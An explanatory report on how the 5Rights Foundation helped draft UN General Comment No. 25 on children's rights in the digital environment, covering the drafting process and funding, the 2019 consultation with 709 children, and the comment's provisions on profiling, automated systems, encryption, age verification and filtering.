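# The 5Rights Foundation and UN General Comment No. 25 on children's rights in the digital environment

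## How 5Rights came to help draft a United Nations text, 2014–2021

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) is an official interpretation of how a 1989 treaty on children's rights applies to digital technology, including artificial intelligence. It has 125 paragraphs over about 20 pages, and is addressed to governments and, through them, to the companies whose services children use. The 5Rights Foundation, a British campaign group, was the Committee's consultant throughout the three-year project and chaired the steering group for the drafting.

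Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, founded 5Rights and chaired it throughout the drafting. The group presses governments and technology companies to build digital services with children in mind. Kidron explained its thinking at the Internet Governance Forum's *Delivering children's rights in the digital world* (2021), a panel of people who had worked on the text. She complained that regulators treat 13 as the age of adulthood online and keep asking children to become more "resilient" to endless scroll, autoplay and public livestreams, which she saw as faults in the product. 5Rights wants rules that cover everyone under 18 and start with how products are designed.

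### The treaty, the Committee and the force of a general comment

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child ("the Convention") sets out the rights of everyone under 18. Every UN member has ratified it except the United States, which has signed but not ratified it. A state that ratifies the Convention becomes a "State party", which means it takes on binding duties and must report periodically to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child ("the Committee"), a body of 18 independent experts.

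Panellists Philip Jaffé, a psychologist who sits on the Committee, and Gerison Lansdown, a British children's rights specialist, explained at the Forum how a review works. The government sends in its report, and in many countries a coalition of charities sends an alternative report, usually a much more critical one. Committee members question the government in Geneva, and the Committee then publishes its concluding observations, the findings and recommendations that the state should act on before its next report. Jaffé said that the Committee has a great many rights to cover and tries not to overwhelm a state, so it has limited room for digital matters.

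A general comment is the Committee's published interpretation of part of the Convention, or of how the whole Convention applies to one theme. By 2019 the Committee had issued more than 20, on subjects from disability to business, according to the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2019). The Committee uses them as a benchmark when it reviews states. *Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General comment No. 25* (Sylwander, 2026) states that general comments are not legally binding but carry significant weight, and that some governments resist the idea that a treaty committee's interpretations should guide them at all.

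People close to the drafting have sometimes claimed more. Sonia Livingstone, the lead author, told Millwood Hargrave in an interview for the journal *Intermedia*, *Children's rights in the digital age*, that general comments are "also legally binding". *The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's General Comment* (Livingstone, Third and colleagues, 2022) likewise described states as bound under international law to implement the Convention "and its General Comments". Sylwander's version is correct, and it is unlikely to understate the comment's force, since 5Rights funded the research. States are bound by the treaty but not by the Committee's interpretation of it, which they may or may not find persuasive. Kidron seems to have understood this. She told the Forum that the comment would lack strength until it became part of international agreements and national law.

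### From a discussion day to a commission

According to Jaffé, the Committee had been aware of the subject since about 2012. In September 2014 it held a Day of General Discussion on digital media and children's rights. The report of that day described digital technology as neither good nor bad in itself from a human rights point of view. It said that states should widen children's access to the technology, protect them when they used it, pass comprehensive laws for both purposes, and give one national body enough authority to coordinate the work.

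Three years later, in *The Case for a UNCRC General Comment on Children's Rights*, Livingstone, Lansdown and Third (2017) found it unclear whether states were taking significant steps in response. The Children's Commissioner for England, a public official who speaks for children's interests, had commissioned their report. They concluded that a general comment on digital media was important and urgent, and proposed a structure for it.

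They argued mainly that states lacked guidance. Many states, perhaps most, did not understand digital change well enough to respond to it. Meanwhile, companies were moving friendship, schooling and health onto for-profit platforms and collecting children's data in ways that seemed to escape oversight. Their examples included live-streamed sexual abuse, typically of children in poorer countries for men in richer ones, and "smart" dolls and teddy bears that record children's conversations and leave them open to hackers. They wanted guidance on the full range of rights because such changes affected virtually every right in the Convention.

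They were just as worried about governments that protect children too much. A refugee child's phone keeps the child in touch with family and lessons, but it can also expose the child to abuse. A ministry that considers only one of these effects will either ignore the danger or take away the phone. The comment kept this concern for balance, and Jaffé later praised the text for resisting the popular story that the digital world is mostly dangerous.

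One objection to the project was that technology might move too fast for any UN text to keep up. Livingstone and her co-authors replied that states could still spot the main trends, deal early with the problems they could foresee and build institutions able to handle later ones. At the Forum, Livingstone said the drafters' own solution was to write principles that would outlast particular products. Another objection was that the Committee had already covered much of the subject. Its 2016 general comment on adolescence refers to the digital world 18 times, and an earlier one deals with business. Livingstone answered in the *Intermedia* interview that the existing work lacked coherence, because different bodies had each taken up a piece of the subject and nobody had brought the pieces together. That seems a fair reason for a new document, though a more modest one than the urgency of the 2017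 report would suggest.

There was little evidence on whether documents of this kind change anything. In 2020, Livingstone pointed to guidelines on children in the digital environment that the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, had adopted in 2018. An evaluation had found that 34 of the Council's member states had changed law or policy to protect children online since 2016. That count starts two years before the guidelines existed, so it cannot show that they caused the changes.

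The main source for events after the 2017 report is Third and Moody's *Our Rights in the Digital World* (2021). Lansdown led the representations to the Committee. In early 2018 the Committee endorsed the proposal and appointed 5Rights as its consultant. Third and Moody do not mention a competition or give a reason for the choice. The 2017 report had already listed the "5Rights framework" in a footnote among recent initiatives on children and digital media.

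### Who did what

Kidron chaired the five-member steering group. Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who has studied children and the internet for more than 25 years, was lead author. Lansdown had helped to prepare several earlier general comments. Amanda Third of Western Sydney University led the workshops in which 709 children gave their views. The fifth member was Jutta Croll of the Stiftung Digitale Chancen, a German foundation. Three members of the UN Committee, Olga Khazova, Amal Aldoseri and Jaffé, coordinated its working group on the comment.

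In the preface to Third and Moody's report, Kidron wrote that 5Rights' steering group took advice from experts, led two consultations and worked with the Committee's working group to draft the final text. 5Rights' descriptions of its own part vary in emphasis. Its 2019 call for responses, *UNCRC general comment on children's rights in relation to the digital environment*, describes 5Rights as "supporting" the Committee, while its later *Five years of General comment No. 25* says it "chaired the Steering Committee developing" the comment. Both are accurate, but a reader of the later one could easily miss that the Committee alone decided to adopt the text and gave it its authority.

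Livingstone, Lansdown and Third, three of the five, also wrote the 2017 case, which argued that the Committee needed such a text. One of them then led the effort to persuade the Committee, and all three helped write the comment. The 2017 report defines digital media with a list that begins with "the internet and mobile technologies" and continues through digital networks, content and services to artificial intelligence and robotics. The Committee's draft of August 2020 has a list that opens with the same words and follows much the same order, and the second paragraph of the comment contains a revised version. Such lists are common in the field, so the resemblance is only a hint about authorship, but it fits with the participants' accounts that the people around 5Rights did a large share of the writing.

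### Two rounds of public comment

The Committee opened the first round in March 2019 with a concept note, a short outline of what the comment might cover, and 5Rights advertised the closing date of 15 May on its website. Livingstone and van der Spuy count 135 submissions. The children's rights charity Humanium, which sent one of them, counts 136 in its *UNCRC landmark adoption of the General Comment on children's rights* (2021). The submissions came from charities, states, academics, intergovernmental bodies and individuals. The private sector sent "rather few", although the text would ask states to regulate it.

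The second round began in August 2020, when the Committee published a full draft, and ran until 15 November. A version for children followed that autumn. The Committee received 142 submissions, according to its notice on the draft, *General Comment on children's rights in relation to the digital environment*, and 5Rights Foundation's *Explanatory Notes*. The respondents included UN agencies, regional organisations, children's commissioners, national human rights institutions, groups of children and adolescents, academics and companies. In its *Submission on Draft General Comment No. 25* (2020), the Child Rights International Network (CRIN) welcomed the draft's wide scope and recommended ways to strengthen the text.

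Alongside the written rounds, the drafters held meetings with experts, about 50 in all, and discussions at the annual Internet Governance Forum. Livingstone, Third and colleagues call the number of submissions "unprecedented" but give no figure for any earlier general comment. Government participation was moderate. Livingstone and van der Spuy count 28 states in the second round, and 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25* gives 40 for the whole process. Even by the larger figure, about four in five of the Convention's 196 parties took no part.

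The drafting process followed the Committee's usual format, not one devised by 5Rights. NICCY's *Optional Protocols and General Comments of the UN Committee*, a guide from Northern Ireland's children's commissioner, describes a standard sequence of outline, comments, draft and further consultation. Child Rights Connect's *When can children participate in the drafting of the General Comment* (2025) shows the Committee again planning two rounds for General Comment No. 27, with separate consultations for children. 5Rights contributed the labour of running the process and, it appears, some of the funding.

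### The money, and a campaign group's place in the drafting

Livingstone said in the *Intermedia* interview that general comments have no budget and depend on outside funding, either from UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, or from civil society. Immediately afterwards she called 5Rights "invaluable" in helping the drafters to consult children and others. This suggests that 5Rights paid for at least part of the work or found people who would, though she did not say so directly. 5Rights' page on the comment lists no donor or sum. The organisations that ran the children's workshops, including several UNICEF country offices, volunteered to do so, and some of the cost therefore fell on them.

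If the Committee can write only the general comments that someone else will pay for, organisations with money and a cause gain influence over which subjects it takes up, and perhaps over what it says about them. 5Rights was already campaigning for rules on the design of digital services, and a UN text in favour of such rules would be useful to it afterwards. In the comment's paragraph on resources, the Committee tells states to make sure that money from business or international cooperation does not interfere with their own mandates, and a UN committee presumably faces the same risk.

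Several facts suggest that the risk was limited here. Outside specialists, including Lansdown, had helped with earlier general comments. The Committee published the submissions it received on the concept note and the draft, so anyone could see what others had asked for. Three of its members worked with the steering group, and the whole Committee had to agree to the result. The drafters also began with different views. *Children vs adults* (Livingstone, Third and Lansdown, 2024) describes tensions between protection and participation, and over children's age and the meaning of their best interests. These facts don't establish how much of the text reflects 5Rights' priorities. Comparing the draft with the final version can show what changed, but not who asked for or resisted each change.

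The fullest accounts of the drafting mention no objections at the time to a campaign group's role. They come from the people who did the drafting, who had little reason to record complaints about their own position, so the omission is weak evidence either way. The close ties continued after 2021. Livingstone now directs Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that the London School of Economics runs jointly with 5Rights, and the centre produced Sylwander's study of the comment's impact.

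### Adoption, publication and launch

The Committee adopted the comment on 4 February 2021 (Livingstone, 2021, *Children's rights in the digital environment*). The UN document is dated 2 March, which 5Rights treats as the anniversary, and the public launch followed on 24 March. Several accounts conflate these events, and Kidron's preface to Third and Moody's report puts the adoption in March.

According to 5Rights Foundation's *Webinar launch of General Comment No 25*, the Committee's chair, Luis Ernesto Pedernera Reyna, opened the launch. Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard critic of the data economy, and the barrister Helena Kennedy gave the keynotes. Kidron then led a discussion with Jaffé, Livingstone and three young people who had contributed to the comment.

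In the same month the steering group issued its *Explanatory Notes*, which explain the comment paragraph by paragraph and give examples from particular countries. The group stated in the notes that they do not have the authority of the comment. This matters because the notes are often more specific. For instance, where the Committee asks states to address risks to children's lives and development, the notes say that states should mandate routine risk assessments by service providers. That recommendation is 5Rights' advice on how to carry out the comment, and governments do not have to answer to the Committee for it.

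## What 709 children were asked in 2019, and what they said

While governments and charities were sending in written comments, 5Rights commissioned a consultation with children. Amanda Third, a member of the steering group, ran it with her colleague Lilly Moody at Western Sydney University. Between May and September 2019, local organisations in 27 countries held 69 workshops for the consultation.

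Two documents with nearly identical titles report the results. 5Rights Foundation's *Our Rights in a Digital World*, a summary subtitled "a snapshot", came out in February 2021. The full report by Third and Moody came out no earlier than 23 May, because it cites web pages that they consulted on that date. The second round of public comment had closed before either was published, so the governments and companies that commented could not have read them beforehand.

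### How the workshops worked

Third's team had already run two international consultations on children's rights and technology. The team compared the results with the draft outline of the comment and looked for subjects on which nobody had yet asked children across different cultures. This produced 14 themes, including privacy, health, digital literacy and trust in adult institutions. It was a sensible way to fill gaps, but it also meant that children were asked only about subjects within the drafters' outline.

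To get enough answers on each theme, the team split the countries into two groups and gave each group about half of the themes. The first group, which included Brazil, Ghana and the United Kingdom, covered health, digital literacy and the commercial side of the internet. The second, which included Canada, Pakistan and the Philippines, covered privacy, violence, identity and adults' attitudes. The published allocation leaves out Cambodia, Kenya, Malaysia and Tanzania. Every workshop began with an activity on children's rights, and each local partner then chose two to four more modules that it thought would suit its participants. A finding about "children across the world" may therefore come from only a few countries.

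The partners included universities, charities and UNICEF offices. Their facilitators received a manual and a 90-minute online training session. Workshops lasted three to five hours. Children filled in standard worksheets, wrote, drew and discussed imaginary situations. The partners worked in 19 languages and held only 12 of the 69 workshops in English. They translated the answers from the other workshops themselves. Third and Moody admit that they could not afford to check the translations, and that they cannot guarantee consistent data because facilitators differed in skill and interpreted the activities differently.

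In Sydney, one researcher coded the answers and grouped them into themes, and a second reviewed the result. Partners in ten countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Jordan and Pakistan, also analysed their own country's data and could correct any misreadings of local customs, but the data from the other 17 countries had no such check.

### Who took part

The table adds up Third and Moody's country figures by UN regional group.

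| UN regional group | Countries | Workshops | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 6 | 19 | 199 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25 | 248 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 6 | 48 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 2 | 6 | 77 |
| Western European and Others | 6 | 13 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 69 | 709 |

Of the 709 children, 52% identified as female and 40% as male, and 8% did not specify. Brazil had the most participants, with 60, and New Zealand the fewest, with six. Those six supplied more than a dozen of the quotations in the full report. India, China, the United States and Nigeria had no participants. The snapshot attributes a remark about buying drugs and guns online to a child in China, but the full report attributes the same remark to Chile.

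The organisers tried to reach children that such exercises usually miss. They recruited disabled children, refugees and migrants, children living on the street, children in trouble with the law, and children from minorities and from poor or rural areas. They do not say how many from each group took part. Apart from deaf children in Portugal and Tanzania, these groups are mostly hard to identify in the results, partly because the authors protected participants by printing only their country, age and gender.

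Some participants were 18 or older, so they were not children under the Convention's definition. Both reports give an age range of 9 to 22, though some accounts of the project give 21 as the upper limit. Neither report gives the number of adults. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child puts the number of countries at 28 in the comment, but both reports and Western Sydney University's project page, *UNCRC General Comment 25*, give 27. The 27 countries in the full report's table account for all 709 participants, so 28 is probably a mistake.

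Third and Moody say that their data are not statistically representative and should not be generalised to wider populations of children. Their headline messages, many of which begin with "Children want" or "Children across the world", are hard to reconcile with that warning. A study of this kind can show that a worry turns up in very different places and how children reason about it, but not how common it is.

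The percentages need careful reading because each covers only the children who did that activity. The full report shows how many children that was for only three of its tables. It omits the number for many other percentages, including those for how many children thought their privacy was under threat.

### What the children said

Most participants thought they needed the internet to exercise their other rights, and some Brazilians called access a right in itself. The Brazilians considered being able to use a device a need, but owning a good phone only a "desire". Children in poorer countries such as Ghana put food, shelter and schooling first.

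Cost was the main obstacle to getting online. Children also mentioned weak signals, power cuts, household chores and a shortage of material in Arabic and minority languages. A 13-year-old girl in Malaysia wished that rural children could "enjoy the benefits of the internet just like the others". Girls in Jordan said that boys could go to internet cafés but that people thought it improper for girls. A deaf 15-year-old girl in Tanzania wanted social networks to work in sign language.

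On privacy, children were more suspicious of companies than of governments, which they tended to think more open about the data they collect. Portugal was an exception: facilitators there noted that children trusted the police, technology companies and their parents more than the government to keep data safe. In an exercise that 202 children completed, 70% would share personal information with a school or doctor and 30% with a company. Only 13% would let a company know their location. (For health records shared with professionals, the table gives 86% and the text beside it 80%, so even these figures are not entirely reliable.)

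Children wanted readable terms and conditions, a way to delete their data permanently and privacy settings that start at the safest level. Many understood how free services make money. Social media is free "because you are the product", wrote a 14-year-old Canadian girl. Not everyone objected to this. A 17-year-old British boy said the platforms could not function without selling data, and a few participants, mostly in poorer countries, hoped to earn money online themselves. A 16-year-old Russian boy planned to earn an income by streaming games "every working day".

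Children disagreed about parental monitoring, even within one country. A Croatian boy of 11 said, "I don't want my parents to spy on my networks," while another, aged 12, thought that parents "should check my messages from time to time". Most children accepted that reasonable rules were in their interests. They complained that parents banned things they did not understand, read private messages, posted photographs without asking and broke their own rules about phones at dinner.

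They also worried about false information. "It's hard to know whether the information is valid or not," a 14-year-old Indonesian girl said. Some wanted lessons in judging sources, while others wanted governments to punish people who spread fake news or companies to put warnings on false sites. Of the 40 children who rated how easily they could find material in their own language, 16 (40%) found political information difficult or very difficult to find. That sample is too small to support any claim about children in general.

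Children took health questions about puberty, menstruation, drugs, depression and suicide to the internet because they were ashamed to ask at home or because nobody around them talked about such things. They did not believe everything they read. A 15-year-old Romanian girl would trust the internet about a cold but would see a specialist for anything complicated. Many children also feared that too much time online damaged their sleep, eyesight, mood or view of their own bodies.

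Children disagreed with adults about play more than they disagreed with each other. Adults tended to value digital games for what they taught, whereas children mainly wanted fun, rest and company. Some children did argue that games were educational when it helped their case: "I can learn a thing or two while I play videogames," said a 13-year-old Croatian boy who wanted to play more. Many participants shared adults' fear of addiction. One Brazilian girl doubted that the internet was the only reason children were no longer out on the streets, because cities had also become more violent.

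Children raised fears about safety throughout, and asked for stricter laws, simple ways to report abuse, and counselling for victims. Third and Moody took these fears seriously but suspected that sensational news coverage had contributed to some of them, such as the alarm over "Momo" and "Blue Whale", supposed online games that pushed children to harm themselves. They also questioned the children's trust in governments. The full report therefore includes the researchers' own arguments as well as what the children told them.

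These answers date from mid-2019. The pandemic soon moved schooling and friendship online for many children, and the authors could only add remarks about it afterwards. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than three years after the last workshop. "New and emerging technologies" was one of the 14 themes, but the published comments about artificial intelligence mostly concern medical scans and the algorithms that choose adverts. Nobody asked these children about chatbots that do homework or act as friends, so their answers are weak support for any particular rule about such products.

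### From the workshops to the text

Kidron wrote in the preface to the full report that the children's views "guided the drafting" of the comment. Western Sydney University, which like Kidron had a stake in the project's success, makes the more modest claim that the project helped the drafters represent children's interests.

In the first paragraph of the comment, the Committee quotes a Nepali boy, a Canadian girl and a Brazilian boy on what technology does for them. A quotation about data in the third paragraph reads as if one child said it, but it combines the words of a 16-year-old German girl and a 17-year-old New Zealand boy. The same paragraph quotes a request from Ghana for help to "manage untrustworthy information online". In the full report, a Ghanaian answer in almost the same words goes on to suggest "blocking websites". This is probably the same answer, in which case someone removed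 the suggestion of blocking before it reached the UN text.

Nine of the comment's 57 footnotes cite the snapshot. All nine support statements about what children reported or felt, and none supports an instruction to states. Some of the cited pages only loosely support the text. For example, the Committee cites a page on identity, culture and religion for a sentence about children using the internet to meet peers and "decision makers", but the page does not mention decision makers.

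The Committee reports only part of what children said about parental monitoring. In paragraph 85 it says that some children wanted more support, especially where they found their parents punitive or too restrictive. The 5Rights Foundation page it cites does include a Filipino child who wanted guidance without control. But the Committee omits that the same page begins with children's wish for parental oversight, and that on the next page they mostly thought their parents' restrictions were in their best interests. In paragraph 76 the Committee asks that monitoring be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities (a growing ability to manage alone), but it cites no children there. The paragraph's main example, a tracking tool that stops a child from reaching a helpline, does not appear among the children's published comments.

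On health, the Committee cites both the snapshot and its own 2016 general comment on adolescence. It cites the snapshot at the start of paragraph 94, on children's searches for information about their bodies and minds, and the 2016 comment in the next sentence, on adolescents' wish for confidential services. It also cites the 2016 comment in paragraph 78, which would let children use online counselling without a parent's consent. The children asked in 2019 wanted confidential sources of health information too, but the Committee had already taken up the subject in 2016.

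The Committee treated play in much the same way. According to paragraph 106, children enjoyed digital play but feared that adults might not understand its importance. The Committee cites the snapshot for the enjoyment and a 2013 general comment for the fear, even though children in the workshops had complained about this too.

These overlaps prove that the text is compatible with much of what children said and that the drafters had read at least some of it, but not that the children changed anything. The themes came from the drafters' outline, and several of the demands were already in older UN documents. Livingstone, Lansdown and Kidron also gave "input and support" to the consultation team, so ideas could have passed in either direction. A demand that appeared in the drafts only after the workshops would be better evidence. Third and Moody write that the findings went into the first full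 draft and that the drafters kept returning to them, but give no example of a passage that changed as a result.

The children's views also differed from the Committee's in places. A 17-year-old boy from New Zealand thought that the digital world "should never restrict expression", while the Committee allows restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Some Brazilian children wanted a right to the internet, but the Committee asked for equal and effective access without declaring a separate right. Children tended to trust governments with their data, whereas the Committee listed both public institutions and businesses as possible threats to children's privacy.

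## What General Comment No. 25 asks of governments and companies

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child begins most of the comment's instructions with "States parties should", even when they concern what a company builds, because companies did not ratify the Convention.

The Committee first sets out four general principles for interpreting every other right (paragraph 8). Non-discrimination means that all children have equal and effective access, and that hateful messages and biased software do not put any of them at a disadvantage (9–11). The best interests of the child must be a primary consideration when people design and manage digital services and when states regulate them (12). The right to life, survival and development covers risks from content, contact, conduct and contract (harmful commercial dealings) (14). Respect for the child's views means that governments consult children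 when making laws and ensure that companies do the same when making products (17). The Committee adds the principle of evolving capacities because a service that suits a 16-year-old may not suit a seven-year-old (19–21).

None of these principles ranks one right above another, so states have to decide which takes priority when rights conflict. When assessing children's best interests, a state has to consider their rights to information, to protection from harm and to be heard, and be open about the criteria it used (para. 13). This openness makes the decision easier to challenge. CRIN had asked for the draft to say explicitly that states must explain such assessments.

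### How the duties reach companies

The Committee says in paragraphs 35 to 39 that businesses should respect children's rights and that states are obliged to make sure they do. These paragraphs cover even companies that intend no harm, because a company can contribute to violence through the way it designs or runs a service (37). States should also consider protecting children from what companies do abroad, if there is a reasonable link between the state and the conduct (48).

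The verbs matter, because a government can "encourage" something with a leaflet but needs a law to require or prohibit it.

| Verb | What the Committee asks of states | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Require | Due diligence by companies on children's rights, including published impact assessments | 38 |
| Require | The highest standards of ethics, privacy and safety, and terms of service explained for children | 39 |
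| Require | Privacy by design in products that affect children | 70 |
| Prohibit | Profiling or targeting children of any age for commercial purposes | 42 |
| Provide for | Collective complaints, including class actions | 44 |
| Encourage | Innovation in children's best interests | 39 |
| Encourage | Labels on whether content is trustworthy or suits a child's age | 55 |

Submissions from CRIN and a group of data protection authorities show that the draft said states "shall" legislate on privacy and on risks of harm. The adopted text uses the weaker "should" in both passages (70, 82), which fits a document that interprets a treaty but is not binding.

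Due diligence means that a company identifies and addresses the ways its business could harm children's rights. A child rights impact assessment is the study it carries out for this purpose. The Committee is not entirely consistent about whether businesses must do one. In paragraph 23 it tells states to mandate assessments for laws and budgets but only to "promote" them among businesses, while in paragraph 38 it tells states to require them of businesses and have the results published. Paragraph 38 is more specific, so it is probably the better guide, but a company that opposed a requirement could cite paragraph 23.

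The ban on commercial profiling is the most far-reaching demand. It covers both known and inferred characteristics, and includes "affinity profiling", in which a child sees an advert because similar people responded to it. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Comments proposal to the drafting Committee on the Rights of the Child* (2020), from a working group of data protection authorities, proposed an exception for companies that could show they had taken full account of children's best interests and had safeguards in place. The Committee adopted the ban without this exception, closing a loophole that would have let companies make the first judgement about their own profiling. The ban leaves open what counts as a commercial purpose. Choosing an advert from a child's browsing history clearly does, but it is harder to classify a video feed that is tailored to keep a child watching and earns its money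 from adverts that don't use profiling.

Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a product from the start. The Global Privacy Assembly wanted the Committee to add privacy "by default", with high privacy settings already switched on. Children in the 2019 workshops had asked for much the same thing, but the Committee left out the reference to defaults.

The Committee asks for complaint systems that are free, safe, confidential and child-friendly. Collective complaints matter because a single child often cannot get evidence or may fear having to reveal private online activity (43). A company's own complaints procedure must not stop a child from going to court or a regulator (48).

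### Artificial intelligence and automated systems

The comment uses the term "artificial intelligence" once, in the list of technologies in paragraph 2. Elsewhere it refers to automated processes and systems, which fits the drafters' wish to avoid naming products that would become outdated.

General Comment No. 25 first addresses discrimination by systems that filter, profile or make decisions using biased, partial or unfairly obtained data about a child (10). 5Rights Foundation's explanatory notes cite the algorithm that graded British exams in 2020, which disproportionately gave students from poorer areas lower grades than their teachers had predicted. States should also make sure that recommendation systems do not put paid content with a commercial or political motive ahead of children's own choices (53).

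Paragraph 62 is the hardest to apply. The Committee "encourages" states to define and prohibit practices that manipulate children's thinking, for example through software that infers emotions. It then says states should ensure that nobody uses automated systems to "affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Taken literally, that rules out a reading app that praises a child for finishing a book. The Global Privacy Assembly, which supported the draft, described the target as influence detrimental to the child. The Committee presumably meant something similar, but the adopted sentence has no such limit.

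The language on policing is weaker. States should ensure that police do not use facial recognition and risk profiling to "unfairly target" children they suspect or have charged (119). This wording permits both tools and barely covers children whom software flags as future offenders before anyone suspects an offence. The general limits on surveillance in paragraph 75 would still apply to those children.

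The Committee does not ask for a right to human review of automated decisions or for any safety test specific to AI. AI products fall mostly under the general duties on impact assessment, privacy and remedies.

### A worked example: a 13-year-old and a tutoring chatbot

If a school tells a 13-year-old girl to practise mathematics with a chatbot, many paragraphs of General Comment No. 25 apply to the chatbot, although the document was not written with such a product in mind.

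Before the launch, the girl's government should have required the company to assess the chatbot's effect on children's rights, publish the result and build in privacy (38, 70). It should also have set standards for schools that buy such tools, to ensure that the tools are suitable for teaching and do not exploit pupils commercially (103). If the company relies on consent to process her data, the consent must be informed and free, and must come from her or a parent, depending on her age and capacity (71). The Committee doesn't set an age for this or explain how consent can be free when the exercise is homework.

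When a tutoring chatbot records a child's mistakes to pick her next exercise, it is profiling her for education, so the ban on commercial profiling in paragraph 42 does not apply. The ban does apply if the company uses the same record to sell her a paid course in fractions. If the company wants to pass the record to a college, the transfer must be transparent and the child or a parent must agree (paragraph 73).

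Suppose a girl types to her mathematics tutor that she has been hurting herself. Her right to life and development supports telling an adult (14), but her right to confidential health information and counselling supports keeping it private (94), and the Committee warns that a parent may be the source of the danger (77). The exemption from parental consent for online counselling (78) does not settle the question, because a mathematics tutor is not a counselling service. Standards for school technology should prevent tools from recording a child's activity and sharing it with parents without the child's knowledge or consent (103).

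Under the best interests principle, the government should weigh all this and explain its reasoning. One country could cite the comment to require an alert to the child's parents, and another could cite it to require a referral to a confidential helpline. A rule requiring the same response in every case would be hard to reconcile with the comment, because the right response depends partly on the child's age and on who is at home.

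### Encryption and the detection of abuse

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it, not the company that carries it. This protects children from snooping but also hides abusers from moderators.

Submissions on the draft were divided over encryption. The Global Privacy Assembly wanted it named as an example of privacy by default. *Statement on the General Comment on Children's Rights*, written by Laitinen, Vaaranen-Valkonen and colleagues on behalf of a Finnish charity and a British coalition of children's charities, warned that "you cannot moderate what you cannot see". It argued that encryption saves companies the cost of moderation but hides crimes against children, which may even increase.

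In paragraph 70 the Committee says that where encryption is "considered an appropriate means", states should consider measures that make it possible to detect and report child sexual abuse, within strict limits of legality, necessity and proportionality. It does not say who decides whether encryption is appropriate, or whether a state may make companies scan messages on a child's phone before encrypting them. Much of the disagreement over encryption is about the second question.

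CRIN's *The impact of encryption on children's rights*, a chapter of CRIN and defenddigitalme's *Privacy and Protection* (2023), reads paragraph 70 together with paragraph 75, which says that digital surveillance of children should not be routine or indiscriminate. On this reading, scanning everyone's messages is disproportionate. CRIN accepts that abusers use encrypted services to share material undetected and that encryption makes grooming harder to investigate. But it objects to treating the issue as privacy against protection, since privacy also protects children. In one of its hypothetical cases, a nine-year-old tries to send a friend photographs of bruises her mother gave her, and her phone flags them as possible sexual images and notifies the mother.

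CRIN's reading is strong, because paragraph 75 covers "any" digital surveillance of children. But the Committee wrote the sentence on detection specifically for encrypted services, and a government that wants scanning can fairly cite it. Opponents of restrictions tend to quote the other half of the paragraph. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Response to UK DSIT Consultation on Age-Based Restrictions*, for instance, stresses the demand for privacy by design.

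### Parents who monitor their children

Alongside its call for proportionate monitoring, the Committee asks states to advise parents on privacy (76). It does not ask states to regulate the makers of tracking apps in particular. The Global Privacy Assembly had proposed that children get a clear signal whenever a parent uses a service to follow their activity or location. This would have settled whether parents may track a child in secret, but the Committee did not adopt it for parents. Paragraph 75 says that surveillance should not take place without a child's knowledge, but it lists only commercial, educational and care settings, not the home.

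One argument for this restraint is that a state that polices how parents supervise their children also intrudes on families, and the Committee wanted guidance to reflect how much those relationships differ (86). CRIN objected instead to the draft's language about balancing protection against autonomy, which it thought made children's rights appear to conflict. The final text dropped that language from the section on evolving capacities but kept it in paragraph 86.

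### Age verification

The Committee calls for "robust" age verification only to keep children from products and services that are illegal for them, such as weapons, drugs or gambling (114). Whether that includes pornography depends on national law. The Committee does not set a minimum age for social media, and says age ratings for games and other play should not curtail children's access to the digital environment as a whole (111). It also lists mandatory identity verification among the practices that may interfere with privacy (68).

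The draft seems to have gone further. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *CDD Joins Scholars and NGOs Calling on UN to Strengthen its Framework* (2020), a group of academics and campaigners thought four paragraphs would require age verification. They feared this would mean collecting more data about children, and asked for any age verification to be proportionate. They also wanted much stricter rules on marketing to children, so their concern can't be dismissed as a defense of industry interests. The adopted text mentions age verification by name once, and says it must be consistent with data protection. It says other age-based systems should collect as little data as possible (55).

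To obey the ban on profiling children, a company must either know which users are children or stop profiling anyone. Livingstone told the Internet Governance Forum that digital companies claim not to know who is a child, although they know a lot about their users, and that it was time to use that knowledge. She conceded that this raised difficult privacy questions. It does, because guessing a user's age from behaviour is itself a form of profiling. The Global Privacy Assembly offered a workable answer, which was to check age with a degree of certainty that matches the risk or give every user the protections that a child needs. The Committee did not include it, so states have to find their own answer.

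### Filters and access to information

In paragraph 56 the Committee says that schools and others should use filters only to stop harmful material, not to restrict children's access to information. Every filter restricts information, so the effect of this rule depends on what counts as harmful. CRIN had warned that governments could use such language to block material on health, sexuality, politics or religion, and had asked the Committee to state that restrictions must not discriminate. CRIN also objected to listing illegal and legal content together.

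The list in paragraph 54 still mixes gender stereotypes and misinformation with pornography and exploitation. As safeguards, a restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary for one of the purposes in the Convention (50), and children should be told the reason for it in language they understand (59). These safeguards would help a lawyer challenge a national ban on information about homosexuality, but they are less use to a school technician who has to decide quickly whether to block a site. CRIN also wanted public institutions, not companies, to settle most disputes over what children may see, but the Committee left moderation with the companies, under rules that must be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

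The drafters generally defended their choices on all four subjects by arguing that the rights have to be applied together. Kidron told the Internet Governance Forum that regulators "can't cherry pick", and feared that anyone who used only part of the comment would produce blunt rules that kept children out of the digital world. This explains the compromises reasonably well, but applying all the rights together is a lot to ask, since most laws deal with one problem at a time.

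### Other changes to the draft

Several smaller requests match changes in the adopted text.

| Subject | Request | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duty | CRIN: replace "misused" services that threaten "well-being" with violations of rights | Companies must prevent uses that cause or contribute to violations (36) |
| Violence | CRIN: replace "risks of harm" with "violence" | "Violence" (82) |
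| Sexual images | CRIN: do not treat consensual "sexting" as violence | Only non-consensual sharing listed (81) |
| Parental consent | Global Privacy Assembly: do not confine it to advertising | Now under privacy in general (71) |
| School lessons | Global Privacy Assembly: add protection of personal data | Added (104) |

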